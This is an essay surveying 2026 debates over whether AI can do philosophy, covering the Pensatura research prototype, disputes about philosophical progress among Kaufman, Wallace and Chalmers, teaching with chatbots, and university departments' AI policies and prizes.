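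Pensatura divides work on a question into AI tasks for researching sources, developing arguments, considering objections and putting together an overall answer. It saves all this work so that later inquiries can use or challenge it. Each argument lists its premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and other arguments can attack either the premises or that claim. When Pensatura interprets a philosopher, it keeps rival readings and separates the philosopher's arguments from its own improvements to them. It can check formalised arguments in Lean and has some means of assessing probabilities.

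For now, the prototype works on philosophical questions about AI research. Clay's example is how much authority a laboratory should give an AI system that helped design the tests used to assess it. The prototype processes about 2 billion tokens a day, and Clay expects that to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027.

An example shows how far a Lean check can go:

1. People are responsible for whatever they do freely.
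2. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint does so freely, since they could have refused.
3. So they are responsible for handing over the wallet.

If Pensatura translates "freely" into the same symbol both times, Lean will accept the argument. But premise 1 is plausible only if "freely" means something like "without being forced", and premise 2 is true only if it means "with the ability to refuse". The mistake is in the translation, which Lean doesn't check. Ambiguity was one of the things even the strongest models had difficulty with in Foster and colleagues' tests. According to Xena, even in mathematics, people should run certain tests before relying on Lean code that an AI wrote.

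The probabilities have a similar limitation, because no experiment will show whether a premise about moral responsibility is 90% or 50% likely to be true. If language models supply the numbers, the numbers will contain whatever biases the models share. Multiplying the probabilities is still useful, because long arguments often seem more convincing than they should. If an argument has four independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, there is only a 66% chance that all four are.

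The record could still be very useful. A critic who rejects one premise could see which conclusions depend on it, and a correction would carry over to later inquiries instead of going unnoticed in a journal. Mistakes like the one about the wallet would also be easier to find, since people could read the premises. But at hundreds of billions of tokens a day, nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of the record, so people would mostly have to rely on other models to find the mistakes.

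Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success for Pensatura's philosophy, a question nobody needed to ask about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, called the project an interesting experiment when he introduced Clay's post, but he doubts its assumption that philosophy is about getting answers.

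## Is philosophy work that a machine could do for us?

Weinberg's doubt would apply to a perfect machine as much as to Pensatura, because the dispute is partly about what philosophy is for. People who do philosophy to get answers should welcome a machine that gets them faster. Clay holds something like this view and hopes to offer "philosophy on demand", first to AI laboratories and later to decision-makers in medicine and government. But a machine's answer may leave most of the work undone for people who want to understand a question themselves or think it through with others.

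### Kaufman's attack

In August 2026, the retired philosopher Dan Kaufman attacked his colleagues' enthusiasm for AI in a Leiter Reports post, *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*. He was answering people who say that nobody would care how a cure for cancer was discovered so long as it worked, and who think the same is true of philosophy.

Kaufman points out that philosophers have disagreed for millennia about every major question, such as whether people have free will and whether anything is objectively right or wrong, and that supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. He concludes that philosophers will never agree on a "pile of truths", so the value of philosophy can't lie in collecting them. In his view, philosophy is much closer to literature than to science. A philosophical work expresses its author's outlook and voice, so it matters a great deal who wrote it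 and in what words. It also matters whom the author talked to, because he thinks philosophy is something people do together, as Socrates did, and not alone with Claude. He adds that a machine without feelings can't understand beauty or obligation, but this is true only if grasping a value requires caring about it.

The lack of agreement is less embarrassing when philosophy is compared with literature. As Philosophy Now's *The P Word* points out, no one minds that the latest prize-winning poet isn't as good as Shakespeare, but people would laugh at a scientist who had got no further than Galileo.

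### Have philosophers settled anything?

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, replied that the endless disagreement is partly a selection effect. Philosophers once argued about whether matter consists of atoms, what motion is, and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. People have made enormous progress on these questions, but they now belong to physics and biology, so nobody credits philosophy with the progress. Suppose philosophers in 1700 argued about ten questions and scientists later answered four of them. Someone who looked only at the six still in philosophy would conclude that philosophical questions never get answered.

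David Chalmers avoids this mistake in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He takes the questions that philosophers regarded as big at the start of a period and asks how much closer they had come to agreeing on the right answers by the end. He concludes that philosophers have converged much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on their own big questions.

Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so the evidence is indirect. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them by 2014 and partly solved another seven. The Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, was not settled until November 2026. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached general agreement on any of the problems in it. The comparison is a little unfair,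 since Hilbert could choose problems precise enough for a proof to settle, while Russell was introducing beginners to some of the most general questions. But philosophers have few big questions that a proof could settle, which is part of the difference Chalmers describes.

Chalmers also cites a 2009 survey that asked professional philosophers 30 questions. Only one view, that there is an external world and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, no view reached 60%. There is little sign that philosophers have converged on Newcomb's problem since then. Of those who picked a side, about 60% favored taking both boxes in 2009 and about 56% did in 2020, though the second survey covered a wider range of philosophers.

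Chalmers had already considered Wallace's point. He answered that physics was only one part of what was once called philosophy, and the part where agreement came most easily. Psychology, linguistics and economics split off later, but he thinks they resolved only a small share of the questions that philosophers cared about in 1809 or 1909. Someone who says that philosophy looks slow because its successful parts become separate fields is explaining the slow progress rather than denying it.

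Wallace also suggested that people have permanently learned some moral truths, such as that slavery is wrong. One reply was that philosophers don't deserve the credit and that a moral consensus can collapse quickly. Chalmers likewise thinks that philosophers' agreement on such questions reflects a change in society as a whole.

Kaufman is right that philosophers have not converged much on the big questions, but he has less reason to say that they never will, because the evidence is about what people have managed so far and Strohmaier expects machines to manage more. However, scientists used measurements to settle whether atoms exist, and nobody knows what to measure to settle whether we have free will.

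Even if machines brought philosophers into agreement, that might not be progress. Chalmers counts only convergence on the truth as progress, and philosophers who took their views from the same two or three models might converge on the models' mistakes. *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (Helton 2024) questions whether ideal philosophical progress involves convergence at all.

### Smaller results

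Philosophers agree much more about which theories fail than about which are true. A.B. Jimenez-Cordero replied to Kaufman that even if philosophers don't accumulate truths, they accumulate results about arguments. One example is Hilary Putnam's objection to behaviourism, the theory that being in pain is just being disposed to wince, groan and so on. Putnam imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show it. If such people are possible, pain isn't a disposition to wince and groan. The objection doesn't tell us what pain is, but anyone who defends behaviourism now has to deal with it. Chalmers also thinks philosophers are especially good at agreeing that a particular theory is wrong. Most accept, for instance, that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, as the example of the stopped clock shows.

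Another commenter said that Kaufman had overlooked formal philosophy, where people prove things. One of Chalmers's examples of agreement involves such a proof. Suppose someone rolls a die and says, "If it landed on an even number, it landed on six." A natural answer is that this statement has a probability of 1/3, the probability of a six given an even number. Some philosophers hoped that the probability of an "if" statement would always equal the corresponding conditional probability, but David Lewis proved in 1976 that it can't always do so.

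Suppose the rule holds whatever we learn about the die. If we learned that it landed on six, the statement would have a probability of 1. If we learned that it didn't, the statement would have a probability of 0. Before we look, the chance of a six is 1/6, so the probability of the statement must be

1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0 = 1/6.

But the rule gave 1/3, so the rule is false.

Philosophers still disagree about what this proof shows. Some conclude that "if" statements aren't true or false in the ordinary way, so they don't have ordinary probabilities. Others keep the probabilities and reject the rule. The commenter who defended formal philosophy accepted that interpreting a result is "softer" than proving it.

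Jimenez-Cordero thinks AI is bound to excel at working out which arguments succeed, because this largely consists of trying one objection after another until one works. But recognising a successful objection isn't mechanical, even if producing objections may be. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, human raters accepted only about a third of a model's counterexamples to simple definitions.

Someone else in the thread posed Kaufman a dilemma. If there are philosophical truths, even small ones about which views are compatible, why wouldn't a fast machine help find them? If there are none, why do philosophy? Kaufman has a good answer to the second question, since people value novels without expecting them to add to a store of truths. The first is harder for him, because he can say that small truths aren't what makes philosophy worth doing, but that is no reason to refuse help finding them.

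### Was functionalism dead?

Kaufman gave functionalism as an example of a theory that keeps coming back. He called it a "dead letter" that philosophers had revived because they were excited about AI. Several commenters disagreed, and one listed work on functionalism from the 1970s to 2016.

The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which asked philosophers about consciousness two years before ChatGPT came out, supports them. Functionalism was the most popular answer, but only 33% favoured it, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021). Another 22% favoured dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical, and 13% favoured the identity theory, on which conscious states are brain states.

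Kaufman then conceded that functionalism was perhaps not dead, but said it was "certainly on its way out" because nobody had adequately answered the objections to it. The survey can't show whether support was falling, since the 2009 version had no question about functionalism, and a theory can be popular even when objections to it remain unanswered. But the figures do show that many philosophers who now apply functionalism to language models could have held it before the excitement about those models began. They also show how divided philosophers were about consciousness, as Kaufman's larger argument would lead us to expect.

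### The book and the writing of it

Wallace thinks it is more useful to ask whether philosophers value the finished work or the process of producing it. His example is *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book about free will, which could matter mainly for its effect on readers or for the thinking Dennett did to write it. If the thinking matters more, no machine can do philosophy for us. If the effect matters more, we have to find out whether a machine can write a book that good. Wallace thinks none can yet and guesses that none will soon, though he isn't confident.

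Mitchell-Yellin, another philosopher in the thread, replied that the answer may differ for the author and the reader. An author might refuse a model's help because working out the argument was the whole attraction of writing the book, while a reader might not care how the author worked it out. On this view, Kaufman and his opponents don't disagree, because he is describing the value of philosophy to the people who do it and they are describing its value to everyone else.

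Kaufman would say that readers also care whose voice they are reading. In the comments under his essay, someone called Roger of Invisible America wrote that philosophy isn't simply literature, because reasons have to meet standards that don't depend on anyone's voice. Another person ran the comment through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and reported that it was 100% AI-generated. Roger neither confirmed nor denied this, but pointed out that even if it was true, it didn't make any of the comment's inferences fail. He was right, but a reader who wanted to know what Roger himself thought might still have felt cheated.

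The philosopher P.D. Magnus has a different reason to doubt that machines could take over the subject. In *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (News For Wombats, 2026), he notes that philosophers, unlike scientists, keep going back to what people such as Descartes wrote. Language models reflect their training text, but developers don't build them to preserve its exact words. Magnus allows that there may be a way around this, and a model that can quote from an online copy of Descartes's *Meditations* already avoids much of the problem. He also quotes Eric Schliesser's prediction that models will edit, referee and summarise papers until nobody else really reads them. Even if those papers were excellent, it is hard to see who would benefit from them if no person read them.

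### Can anyone understand for someone else?

Downes thinks AI may be just what people need if they care about the questions themselves. If AI solved the problem of consciousness, he says, the solution would be a loss only to those whose jobs depend on keeping the question open. But people who care about consciousness usually want to see why an answer is right, and being told the answer doesn't show them that. Peter had only been told the answer when he took Emily's word that plagiarism is a form of stealing.

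One of Kaufman's readers gave a more serious example. Someone who wants to know why rape is wrong can consult the Talmud, Simone de Beauvoir or an AI, and the AI will probably give a fairly complete answer. But this reader thinks that only people who work out the answer themselves, alone or in conversation, will come to see women in vulnerable situations differently.

All of this applies to people too. Emily couldn't understand plagiarism for Peter either, and nobody understands free will just by learning what Dennett concluded. But a teacher can help a student understand. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests doubling the sides, then realises that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries sides of three feet, which gives nine. Socrates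 draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Socrates says that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions.

A machine could ask the same questions without understanding geometry, just as a book can teach geometry without understanding it. But a fixed list of questions doesn't help when a student says something unexpected. If the boy had asked how long the diagonal was, and complained that no fraction of a foot gave exactly the right length, a good teacher would have recognised an important discovery. A philosophy teacher often has to tell a good objection from a bad one that sounds similar. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted too many bad objections, so a student who relied on it could be convinced by a bad argument.

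That is a lack of philosophical skill, and later models may have more of it. A machine with enough skill could teach well even if Searle is right that programs understand nothing. Kaufman could reply that students also learn from seeing that a question matters to their teacher. That may well be true, but people also come to love philosophy by reading authors who died centuries ago.

A human teacher or a chatbot can spoil the exercise by giving the answer too soon. A good human teacher knows when to withhold it, but a chatbot will usually write the essay if a student asks. A developer could instruct a chatbot to ask questions instead, but the student could easily switch to another chatbot.

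But people don't always need to understand. A hospital that has to decide by tomorrow which patient gets a transplant might do well to follow good advice that its staff only partly understand, just as patients follow good medical advice. Clay has this kind of need in mind. The hospital would still have to know that the advice was good. Doctors can point to patients who recovered, but Pensatura has no comparable record of being right about ethics.

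Researchers rarely have to decide quickly. In *AI-era philosophy must rediscover the lost art of taking our time*, Oderberg (2026) complains that AI adds to the demand for people to produce more and faster, leaving less time for thinking. He doesn't want to go back to a time before AI, but he wants academics and students to manage it in a way that works for them.

### Bans, prizes and a conference

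In November 2026 the philosophy department at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, voted unanimously to ban AI from its courses. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*, the ban covers summarising readings, brainstorming, research, drafting and editing. The department says that philosophy cultivates students' abilities to think, read, write, speak, reason and live ethically, and that "AI undermines all of these goals". Shane Ewegen, a professor there, said the department also wanted to avoid six policies that contradicted one another. For now the ban applies to the philosophy faculty too. None of the current members want to use AI, but they wouldn't impose the ban on new colleagues.

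If nobody can understand for someone else, the department has good reason for much of its ban on AI. A student who has a chatbot summarise Kant misses the practice of working out what Kant meant. This is a weaker reason to ban a program that only asks students questions about their own drafts. One commenter doubted that the department could enforce the ban. Another thought the ban was meant to persuade students not to use AI.

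Wallace's department, History and Philosophy of Science at Pittsburgh, has drafted a more permissive policy for graduate students (reproduced in Weinberg, 2026, *Pitt HPS's AI Policy*). Students may discuss their ideas with a model as they would with a fellow student, and normally need not disclose it. They may also use a model to write code or translate texts if they disclose it and fully understand what they are using it to do. They may not let it write or edit the text of their research papers or dissertations, even to improve the style.

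One reason the draft gives is that a philosophical argument is hard to separate from its wording. In the earlier claim that someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint does so freely, a model might change "freely" to "willingly" because it sounded better, which would turn a debatable premise into a false one. The draft also says that students need to learn to write for themselves before they can use AI well. Wallace's suggestion that readers may value only the finished work is compatible with this, because students write partly to learn.

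Magnus drafted the rules on AI in theses for his department at the University at Albany. News For Wombats' *Our AI policy* (2026) explains that students may not have AI write any part of a thesis or correct a whole section at once, but may use tools that suggest changes to one sentence at a time. His colleagues disagreed about using chatbots for brainstorming, so the guidance on that is more cautious. Daily Nous' *Does Your Department Have an AI Policy?* reports that the University of Edinburgh's philosophers have adopted a default policy that instructors can override. Trinity, Pittsburgh and Albany all want students to write their own sentences, but Trinity forbids students to talk through their ideas with AI, while Pittsburgh allows it.

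The Marc Sanders Foundation is running something closer to an experiment on professional research. Weinberg reports that it will offer a prize for essays that may use AI alongside its usual prize in the philosophy of mind, which doesn't allow AI. Each is worth $20,000, and the journal *Analytic Philosophy* will publish both winners, so readers can compare them. But two essays can't show much about the effect of AI, especially since the best philosophers might all enter the same competition. The foundation also relies on authors to be honest about what they used.

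Seth Lazar, the associate editor who shared the ban at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, is the executive editor of a new series, *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*. It will have an annual volume and a conference in Washington, DC. In the announcement, which Weinberg published in October, Lazar writes that the series is based on a view of progress as "more than just the accumulation of true claims", and that the conference is a big part of how the series is meant to contribute. He thinks meeting in person matters more now that models can write plausible papers.

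A conference can test whether speakers understand their arguments in a way that a paper can't, because they have to answer objections on the spot. Someone who had Claude write a paper and never understood it would probably struggle. If they then mastered the argument, they might do very well, and the audience might learn just as much as if the speaker had written it, though Kaufman would still want to know whose ideas they were.
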